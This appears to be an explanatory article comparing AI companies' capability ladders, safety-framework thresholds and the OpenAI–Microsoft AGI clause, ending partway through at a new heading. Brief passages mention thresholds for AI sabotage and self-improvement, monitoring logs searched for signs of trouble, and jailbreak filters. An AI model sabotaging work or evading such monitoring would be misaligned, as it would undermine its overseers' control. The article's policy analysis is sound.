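# AI companies' capability levels as commitments, marketing and contract triggers

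## What capability levels are and what companies attach to them

AI companies publish scales that rank what AI systems can do. A capability level is a named step on such a scale. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has called one step "Agents", and researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have called one "Expert". Some scales only describe progress. With others, a company promises to add protections once a model reaches a given step, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, does in its safety policy. From 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached the level called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

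Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across most tasks, but definitions differ. OpenAI's charter, which sets out the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also contains an early example of a commitment tied to a capability level. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

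Companies use capability levels in three ways. A capability ladder is a set of levels that describes progress without requiring the company to do anything when a system reaches one. A capability threshold is a level that, once reached, requires the company to act, usually by putting safeguards in place against misuse, theft or loss of control of the model. Companies write their thresholds into a safety framework, a published policy that links each threshold to its safeguards. These policies contain if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place". A contract trigger is a level in an agreement between two companies that money or intellectual property depends on. The wording of a level doesn't reliably show how it is used, since a phrase like "can do the work of an organization" could serve any of the three purposes.

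It helps to take any such scheme apart into five pieces:

- the definition of the level
- the evidence that would show a system has reached it
- the person or body that makes the determination, meaning the formal decision that a system has or has not reached the level
- what follows from that decision
- who can amend the text

For anyone relying on the scheme, the other four parts matter at least as much as the definition, which is what people tend to argue about. If the definition is vague and there is no agreed test, the outcome depends almost entirely on whoever decides whether a model has reached the level. A company that can rewrite a threshold shortly before a model reaches it has made a weaker promise than one that needs someone else's approval to change it.

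### Two ladders

OpenAI's capability levels became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the company had shown them to employees at an all-hands meeting. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) reprinted the wording of the five levels from the internal document. Level 1 (Chatbots) is AI that can hold a conversation, Level 2 (Reasoners) is AI that solves problems as well as people do, Level 3 (Agents) is AI that takes actions, Level 4 (Innovators) is AI that helps with invention, and Level 5 (Organizations) is AI that can do an organization's work.

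OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2, according to Goldman (2024) in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. They described a Reasoner as a system that can do basic problem-solving as well as someone with a doctorate working without tools. The Edge Singapore reported that an Agent would be able to spend several days acting on a user's behalf. These descriptions don't amount to a test, because they leave out how many problems a Reasoner must solve, which ones, and how often an Agent may fail.

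AGI is not on the list, as Goldman pointed out at the time. It might be Level 4, Level 5 or a later level that OpenAI had yet to announce. The omission was odd, because OpenAI's mission and its contract with Microsoft both referred to AGI. It also meant that OpenAI could claim progress through the levels without saying anything about the contract.

OpenAI's executives and senior leaders drew up the levels and planned to adjust them after hearing from employees, investors and the board. On July 23, 2024, the company posted on X, "This is a work in progress and we'll share more soon" (quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence*, 2024). OpenAI does not seem to have officially revised the levels since. Its researchers also drafted a longer paper on levels, but the company did not publish it.

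Google DeepMind's ladder is older and much more explicit. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, sort systems on a grid. One side of the grid is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, with just two columns: narrow systems, which do one clearly bounded task or set of tasks, and general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Below the performance levels sits a Level 0 for things like calculators that involve no AI. The rest run as follows, with narrow systems as examples:

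- Level 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better (simple rule-based programs)
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults (voice assistants such as Siri)
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile (the image generator DALL-E 2)
- Level 4, Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile (the chess computer Deep Blue)
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than everyone (AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins)

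The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of people literate and fluent in English. To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must perform at that level or above on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. They therefore rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" and left every higher cell in the general column empty.

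The cut-offs are harder to apply than they look. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark (a standard set of tasks on which to score a system), and they decline to set the share of tasks a system would have to pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. Anyone can show that a system falls short of a level by finding ordinary human tasks that it fails, but showing that it has reached the level requires a benchmark, which the paper leaves to others. The grid is coarser still on generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that it classes every system as either narrow or general, and they proposed five degrees of generality instead.

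Morris and colleagues rate a system by what it can do in a demonstration, whether or not anyone has put it to use. They criticize OpenAI's charter definition of AGI for relying on economic value, which usually shows up only after deployment, because a firm may hold back a capable system for legal or social reasons. They also try to place other people's definitions of AGI on their own grid, where most fall at Competent and OpenAI's falls at Exceptional. Two people can therefore use the term carefully and still be two levels apart, one thinking of the median skilled adult and the other of the top 1%.

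Google DeepMind has revised these levels twice. The September 2025 version of the paper renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso". In March 2026, a group including three of the original authors made a more serious change by proposing a new method in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Testers would give the AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. This would produce a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of the single level given in the 2023 paper.

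Burnell and colleagues also changed the comparison group from the skilled adults used in 2023 to a sample meant to represent all adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, which is a lower bar. A system that beats half of these adults at chemistry problems may still trail most chemists, so a 50th-percentile score under the new method does not make a system "Competent" under the old one. The new paper is stricter about evidence. It calls for tasks that developers have not seen and for an independent third party to audit both tasks and results. But Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate, especially for measuring attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and they show profiles only of hypothetical systems.

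### Thresholds and the AGI clause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, which it called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that had followed by early 2026. The RSP's best-known term is the AI Safety Level (ASL), a numbered tier inspired by the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. An ASL could at first describe either a model or the protections around it, but since October 2024 it has described only the protections. ASL-3, for example, includes automatic filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass those filters, and security against theft of the model.

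The capability thresholds are separate from the ASLs. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, has four. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth, the automated-research threshold, covers AI that could replace Anthropic's research staff or that greatly speeds up AI progress. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. The policy has had nine versions in under three years. The company's board approves changes to it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

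OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a model as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open up new ones. The framework calls for safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

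OpenAI's "High" label triggers different requirements in different areas. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, it triggers both security controls and safeguards against misuse in biology and chemistry, but only security controls in self-improvement. The commentary also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical. OpenAI speaks of thresholds before it has proof that a model has reached them. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then still unreleased, and this standard is much easier to meet than showing that Astra had the capability.

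Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Each CCL marks a capability that could lead to severe harm unless the company adds protections.

The main contract trigger is the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, pieced together its history from the companies' announcements and press reports. Microsoft's licence covered technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board would determine when AGI had arrived. A 2023 agreement added a second test, Sufficient AGI, based on the profit a system could generate. From October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration. In April 2026, the companies agreed on payments that would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*). Willison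 took this to be the end of the clause.

| Scheme | Definition of the level | Evidence | Who makes the determination | What follows | Who can amend the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five levels (ladder) | A short phrase for each level | No published test | OpenAI's executives | Nothing | OpenAI's executives, after feedback |
| Levels of AGI (ladder) | Percentile of skilled adults on most tasks | A benchmark still to come | Nobody in particular; the authors rated the 2023 systems | Nothing | The paper's authors |
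| Anthropic's RSP (thresholds) | Ability to enable or cause specific catastrophic harms, or to automate research | Evaluations and other evidence, written up in Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards, safety projects or public reporting, depending on the threshold | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (thresholds) | High: amplifies existing routes to severe harm. Critical: opens new ones | Evaluations and expert assessments | OpenAI's management, on the advisory group's recommendation | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development | OpenAI |
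| Google DeepMind's CCLs (thresholds) | A capability that could lead to severe harm without protections | The company's evaluations | Google DeepMind | Security and deployment safeguards | Google DeepMind |
| AGI clause, 2019 to April 2026 (contract trigger) | The charter definition; from 2023 also a profit test | No public test for the charter definition; about $100 billion in profits for Sufficient AGI | OpenAI's board; from October 2025 an expert panel also had to verify | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology change | OpenAI and Microsoft together |

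As the last column shows, each company can rewrite its own ladder or safety framework, though the internal procedure required varies. OpenAI could not change the AGI clause in its contract with Microsoft unless Microsoft agreed.

### One model under different schemes

Suppose a company trains a model that can do all the work of its research scientists and engineers, at about twice what they cost. The model also does most other desk work roughly as well as the median professional.

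The model is at least an Innovator, and arguably an Organization, on OpenAI's five-level scale. OpenAI may announce the new level or say nothing, and it has no obligations either way. The model looks like the first "Competent AGI" on Google DeepMind's grid. That classification would also oblige no one to act, and without a benchmark it would be an informed opinion that others could dispute.

The same result, at twice the cost, would meet Anthropic's automated-research threshold, which is reached when models could fully substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic's plan at this point includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble, systematic tests of the model's behavior, and a published Risk Report that at least one outside expert has reviewed. At OpenAI,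 the model would very likely count as High for self-improvement, which brings security controls, and management would have to consider whether it was Critical.

If OpenAI had trained this model in 2024, with the AGI clause in force, its board would have had to decide whether a system on a par with the median professional "outperforms humans" at most economically valuable work. It would not on the reading of Morris and colleagues, who place the charter's AGI at the 99th percentile, but it would on a looser reading, because it matches half of all professionals and can work without rest. If the board had said yes, the model would have fallen outside Microsoft's licence. The profit test would have depended on whether the system could earn about $100 billion, which a cognitive test score does little to predict. If OpenAI had trained the same model in May 2026, the board's answer would not have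 changed any payment to Microsoft.

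## The case that safety thresholds are commitments

The companies that publish safety thresholds present them as promises. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections, and OpenAI writes that its High and Critical thresholds "map to specific operational commitments". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Holden Karnofsky give the fullest defense of this reading. Karnofsky developed the idea with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. METR and Karnofsky argue that a company can sensibly promise protections for a model that doesn't exist yet, and that the promise will lead the company to start building them sooner.

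### The if-then argument

Karnofsky makes the case for if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He calls the threshold a "tripwire" and pairs it with a promise to delay release or further development if the protections aren't ready when a model reaches it. His main example is a model that could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The company would release such a model only in a form that kept even a determined user from getting the advice, and would store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the company couldn't do both, it would not release the model or keep it.

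The two protections guard against different people. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may stop an ordinary user, but it won't stop a thief who has the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone with the weights can undo the training.

A promise like this is easy to make early, because the company has to act on it only if the capability appears. Someone who expects dangerous models next year, and therefore strong protections next year, can support the same text as someone who thinks such models are decades away and expects the company to do little more than run some tests. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes this point about people who want a moratorium on AI and people who think it is too early to worry. If the tests are accurate enough, development stops only where danger appears. A 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*, offered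 RSPs as a concrete first step to campaigners for a pause in AI development. The essay welcomed their campaign but said the campaign lacked "any sort of coherent policy position".

A company gives up almost nothing on the day it signs a commitment, so outsiders learn little from the signature about what the company will do once the protections become expensive.

METR also expected the promise to change work inside the company. Unlike a general principle of caution, a threshold with named safeguards shows managers whether to spend next year's budget on security, filters or alignment research (work on making models behave as intended), because the company has to succeed at those safeguards if it wants to keep building more capable models. Karnofsky gives the best evidence for this effect in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he looks back on his time advising Anthropic on the policy.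 He credits the RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules) on the subject of chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built better filters largely because of pressure from the policy. Other teams then had to fit the filters into the company's products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies that host the models to run the filters too. Most of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky doubts that they would have cooperated without a public goal that the leadership backed.

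Karnofsky is an insider, and we can't observe what Anthropic would have done without an RSP. But he also reports results that count against his project. He is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved all the effort it got, and he worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from routine security.

The last part of the argument is that one company's commitments can influence other companies and regulators. METR hoped that companies would try out tests and protections on themselves, that outsiders would criticize the results, and that regulators could then borrow whatever had worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks after Anthropic, and OpenAI's 2025 framework acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that it drew on Meta's framework in choosing which dangers to track. California, New York and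 the European Union now require large developers to have a framework. Karnofsky concedes that lawmakers have not come close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards, or a pause under set conditions, which would burden companies most.

Neither Karnofsky nor METR thought voluntary promises would be enough. METR described RSPs as a first step and expected them to fall short of containing the risks. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that one should not expect such promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He thought the promises' long-run success would probably depend on qualified outside auditors and regulation.

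### How the mechanism worked at Anthropic

The first version of the RSP, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic (2023) compared the scheme to the safety tests that car and aircraft makers run before selling a product. An ASL-3 model was one that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised not to deploy such a model if world-class red-teamers, experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, could show any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. This went further than a promise to run the tests, which a company can keep whatever the results.

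Anthropic wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, the company called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP".

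Version 2, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, is the most detailed working example of an if-then commitment. This account is based on its last edition, version 2.2, from May 2025.

The process started from a threshold, such as CBRN-3, which covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic defined it as the ability to significantly help "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate science degree) obtain, make or use such weapons. To judge whether the help was significant, Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. The fixed date matters because a model compared only with last year's models might always seem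 to add little.

Even so, the definition was loose. Anthropic wrote of helping people to create or obtain weapons "and deploy" them in the policy's summary table, but used "or deploying" in the appendix. A model that could help only with production would meet the appendix's wording but perhaps not the table's. Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and it kept a confidential list of the abilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections.

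Version 2 didn't define the threshold by a test score either. It replaced the tests that Anthropic had specified in advance with a requirement that Anthropic make the case that a model was far enough below the threshold. If Anthropic couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky's 2024 essay helps show what such a case might rest on. Ideally, testers would give novices the model, some money and basic equipment, give a control group everything except the model, and compare how many people in each group made a weapon. He suggests that if an attacker with perhaps $50,000 and six months had a better than 10% chance of success, that might count as substantial. Nobody can run this experiment safely. Testers can instead ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive, and most tests are much simpler, such as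 sets of biology questions.

A model that answers those questions worse than people without AI help probably can't stand in for an expert adviser, so Anthropic can keep it under the ordinary ASL-2 protections. If the model does better than those people, that doesn't prove it could guide a novice through months of laboratory work. But Anthropic can no longer use its easiest argument that the model couldn't, and must find a better one or move to ASL-3.

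By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its models passed most of the quick tests and that even an extensive laboratory trial had not settled the question. The burden of proof determined what Anthropic should do, but it did much less to fulfil METR's hope that people who disagree about risk could agree on a trigger, because they could now disagree about whether a model had reached it. Anthropic conceded that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

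The full assessment was too much work to repeat for every small update. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. One sign was a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. The other was that six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had built up. A model that met either condition went on to the full assessment, which had four parts:

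- a map of the most likely and most damaging ways to misuse the model
- tests of whether the model had the skills that each of these would take
- a serious attempt to get the best possible performance out of the model, including from versions without safety training, since an attacker might steal or jailbreak it
- an informal forecast of how much the results might improve before the next round

Staff then argued in a Capability Report that the threshold was still sufficiently far away, and recommended what to do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. If they chose to deploy, they first had to share the report and their reasoning with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

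If Anthropic could not show that a model was below the CBRN-3 threshold, the model had to meet both the deployment and security standards of ASL-3. The deployment standard required that red-teamers with realistic resources be highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. The security standard covered theft of the weights by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not by states that single out Anthropic as a target. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy about 5–10% of its employees. A second document, the Safeguards Report, went for approval to the same two officials, who had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. Anthropic also had to check that the model didn't need safeguards stronger than ASL-3.

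If the safeguards weren't ready, the two officials could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking the model's answers in one field or moving its weights to an isolated network. If those fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any new model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security. This pause was narrower than many people had in mind, because missing deployment safeguards would not stop training as long as the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to rarely need the harshest measures.

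Anthropic had defined the safeguards a threshold would require only where ASL-3 was enough. For CBRN-4, which covered substantial help to state weapons programs, it wrote that it expected to require ASL-4 protections and would describe them later. When a commitment doesn't specify its safeguards, staff don't know what to build and outsiders can't check whether the company has complied.

### Frameworks at other companies

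OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry closely resembles Anthropic's CBRN-3. It covers a model that gives novices with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. OpenAI measures this assistance against the tools available in 2021, two years before Anthropic's baseline, which should make the threshold slightly easier to reach. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws.

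OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement are unusually concrete. A model is High if it helps the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. One test for Critical is whether a model can cut the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to about four weeks, and sustain that pace for several months.

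OpenAI's strictest promise, which applies at the Critical threshold, is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. As written, this is stricter than version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which allowed temporary measures first. However, OpenAI also writes the standard it must meet to end the halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework, but it was still applying the existing thresholds in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* designated Astra OpenAI's first Critical model.

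Google DeepMind began with a looser framework. The 2024 version listed Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and possible safeguards, but, as Karnofsky pointed out in his essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the company would decide case by case which safeguards went with which level. The September 2025 revision recommends a security level for each CCL and adds a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

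Meta's February 2025 framework defines its thresholds by outcomes. Meta lists catastrophic scenarios and rates a model Critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry one out, in which case Meta would stop developing it. In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, instead set limits on behavior. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. A highly capable model that reliably refuses would pass, so this limit tests xAI's safeguards more than the model's capabilities.

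Some of this activity followed from a joint promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company was to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable", with input from trusted parties such as its home government, and explain how it had chosen them. The companies also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep a risk below the threshold. Williams and Freund counted only twelve companies with frameworks in March 2026, so at least four of the sixteen still had none a year after the deadline.

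### Which words bind

Companies mix firm and soft language in the same documents, so a reader has to separate the two to know what a company has promised.

| Text | Firm wording | Wording that leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP, version 2.2 | Without proof of safety, Anthropic "will act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold; it "will pause training" if ASL-3 security is missing | Testing "should ideally" take about a month; Anthropic "may also solicit" outside views before final decisions |
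| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | "Halt further development" at Critical until a standard exists | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2024 | The company "would put on hold further deployment or development" | "Or implement additional protocols" |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "Commit not to develop or deploy" | Each company sets its own thresholds |

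"Will" and "require" express a duty, while "aim to", "expect" and "may" express a hope or a permission. For example, Anthropic wrote that it would "aim to" be at or near ASL-3 security by the time its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If it had reached that level of security late, it would not have broken a promise.

But a firmly worded commitment can still depend on the company's own judgment. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Anthropic's rule on doubtful cases is the strongest clause in the table because it settles in advance what happens when the evidence is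 unclear, but the Responsible Scaling Officer still made the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy.

Companies have also written exceptions into their commitments. METR recommended one in 2023, so that cautious developers wouldn't slow down while reckless ones pressed on. A company could continue if it believed the risks from its rivals were unacceptably high and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Version 1 of Anthropic's RSP made an exception for an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund. Version 2 widened it considerably. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In exchange, it promised to acknowledge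 the overall danger, including from its own systems, and to press the US government for regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

A safety commitment can have value even if it includes an exit clause, as treaties and insurance policies do. Without one, a company that thought it might have to pause while competitors overtook it would probably not sign at all. The commitment's value depends on what a company must do to use the clause. METR's version would require it to declare publicly that it was doing something dangerous, which few executives would do lightly.

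### A promise its maker can change

The most obvious objection is that Anthropic never needed a way out, because it could rewrite the policy with its own board's approval. A critic argued in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company has not committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time". On this view, Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought a pause wise when the time came, since otherwise they would change the text, and the policy did not state that condition. The critic thought Anthropic should have presented the RSP as an internal document shared for transparency, with no promise about the future.

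Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and he regrets that it gave people a stronger impression. But he argues that the scheme did not depend on ironclad promises, because a company will work to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has publicly linked to safety. After Anthropic published its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, colleagues who were considering a change to the filters often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that would have increased risk.

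The amendment procedure also made weakening a promise more embarrassing, because version 2 required Anthropic to publish any new text before it took effect and log what had changed. Williams and Freund similarly argue that, while the promise to pause stood, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators.

This reply was tested in February 2026, when version 3 of the RSP dropped the implied promise to pause. The change hurt Anthropic's reputation. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz devoted a post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), to trust and how far the company had broken its promises. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people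 had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such complaints, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

Anthropic accepted the embarrassment and made the change anyway. The prospect of embarrassment seems to have been enough to get the company to build filters that were difficult but practical, but not to keep a promise that might have stopped development while rivals continued. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company will unilaterally pause or significantly slow its work because of a policy like this. If he is right, a threshold can commit a company to practical safeguards, but someone outside the company will need to enforce a promise to stop.

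## The case that capability levels are marketing

Critics argue that capability levels work mainly as advertising, because the company that defines the levels also decides whether and when to announce that its model has reached one. They point out that the wording is often vague, that no outsider judges whether a model qualifies, and that companies tend to announce levels alongside new products, when reporters are already paying attention.

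The charge that capability levels are marketing covers two claims that need different evidence. One is that capability ladders and talk of AGI advertise how powerful a company's systems are. The other is that safety thresholds advertise how responsible the company is. Thresholds may also advertise power, since calling a model too dangerous to sell without safeguards suggests that it is very capable.

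### From Level 2 to the "AGI era"

OpenAI claimed to have moved up a level in September 2024, two months after its five-level scale became public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a T-Mobile investor event that the new o1 models had taken the company from Level 1 to Level 2 (Reasoners), and that Level 3 would follow fairly quickly. OpenAI had reported that o1 outscored experts with doctorates on a set of hard science questions. That was relevant evidence, but nobody could check the claim because there was no published test for Level 2.

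Altman was less consistent about AGI. In December 2024, he predicted at a New York Times conference that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". A month later, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. When CNBC asked him in August 2025 whether the newly released GPT-5 had brought AGI closer, he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term". These statements are compatible, because a milestone can be both near and badly defined, but OpenAI kept using the term when it had something impressive to show.

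It did so most prominently at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, made several statements of varying strength about AGI to reporters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports a more careful remark: "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." He added that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes him as saying of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model," though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

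When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman said the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this account from Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack.

The answer considerably helps the critics. Until the AGI clause ended in April 2026, a statement like this from OpenAI's president could have started a dispute about Microsoft's rights, but by September it committed the company to nothing. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had no reason not to use it as one. He also predicted that every headline would quote "AGI era". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) soon left out Brockman's hedges and reported that he had told reporters Astra qualified as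 AGI.

The timing was also convenient for OpenAI, which was trying to retake the technical lead from Anthropic and preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $852 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* acknowledged that Brockman might well be right, but pointed out that he was an interested party speaking "at a moment when the declaration is worth money".

OpenAI was more restrained in writing. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't call the model AGI or place it on the five-level ladder, although OpenAI could have made a decent case for Level 4 (Innovators). Astra had just helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer called the post "very matter of fact" and asked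 whether OpenAI presented AI as a tool for marketing reasons. Brockman said the framing reflected a belief in human control, but added that the team spends a lot of time on how to present its work.

In the same interview, recorded before the launch, he said that OpenAI had once expected AGI to be a point in time that everyone would recognize, but that people instead have their own definitions of "this blurry thing". If he is right, someone who hears that the AGI era has begun learns that Astra meets Brockman's definition, but little about what Astra can do.

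### What Astra's results could support

Astra was a large advance, and an outside organization, the ARC Prize Foundation, measured part of it. The foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

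OpenAI's post gives Astra's score as 99.9%, next to 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models took the test under different conditions. In the foundation's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In the standard setup it scored 62.7%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that this is the figure to compare with Sol's 7.8%. The outlet admitted that its own launch coverage had used the wrong pair of numbers. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large, but a reader who saw only the first pair would have thought that Astra had essentially solved the test.

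When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that even a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It kept to that position afterwards, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Mike Knoop, a co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Testing OpenAI's charter definition requires a different kind of evidence, because the definition refers to most economically valuable work. OpenAI has its own benchmark for such work, GDPval, but TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials left it out. Brockman had described AGI in a way that is easier to test in an earlier interview, predicting an AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, according to a transcript reposted on Versolexis. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that was scored with partial credit for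 unfinished tasks. This was the highest score in OpenAI's table, but it doesn't establish that Astra can do almost any such task.

### Safety as a selling point

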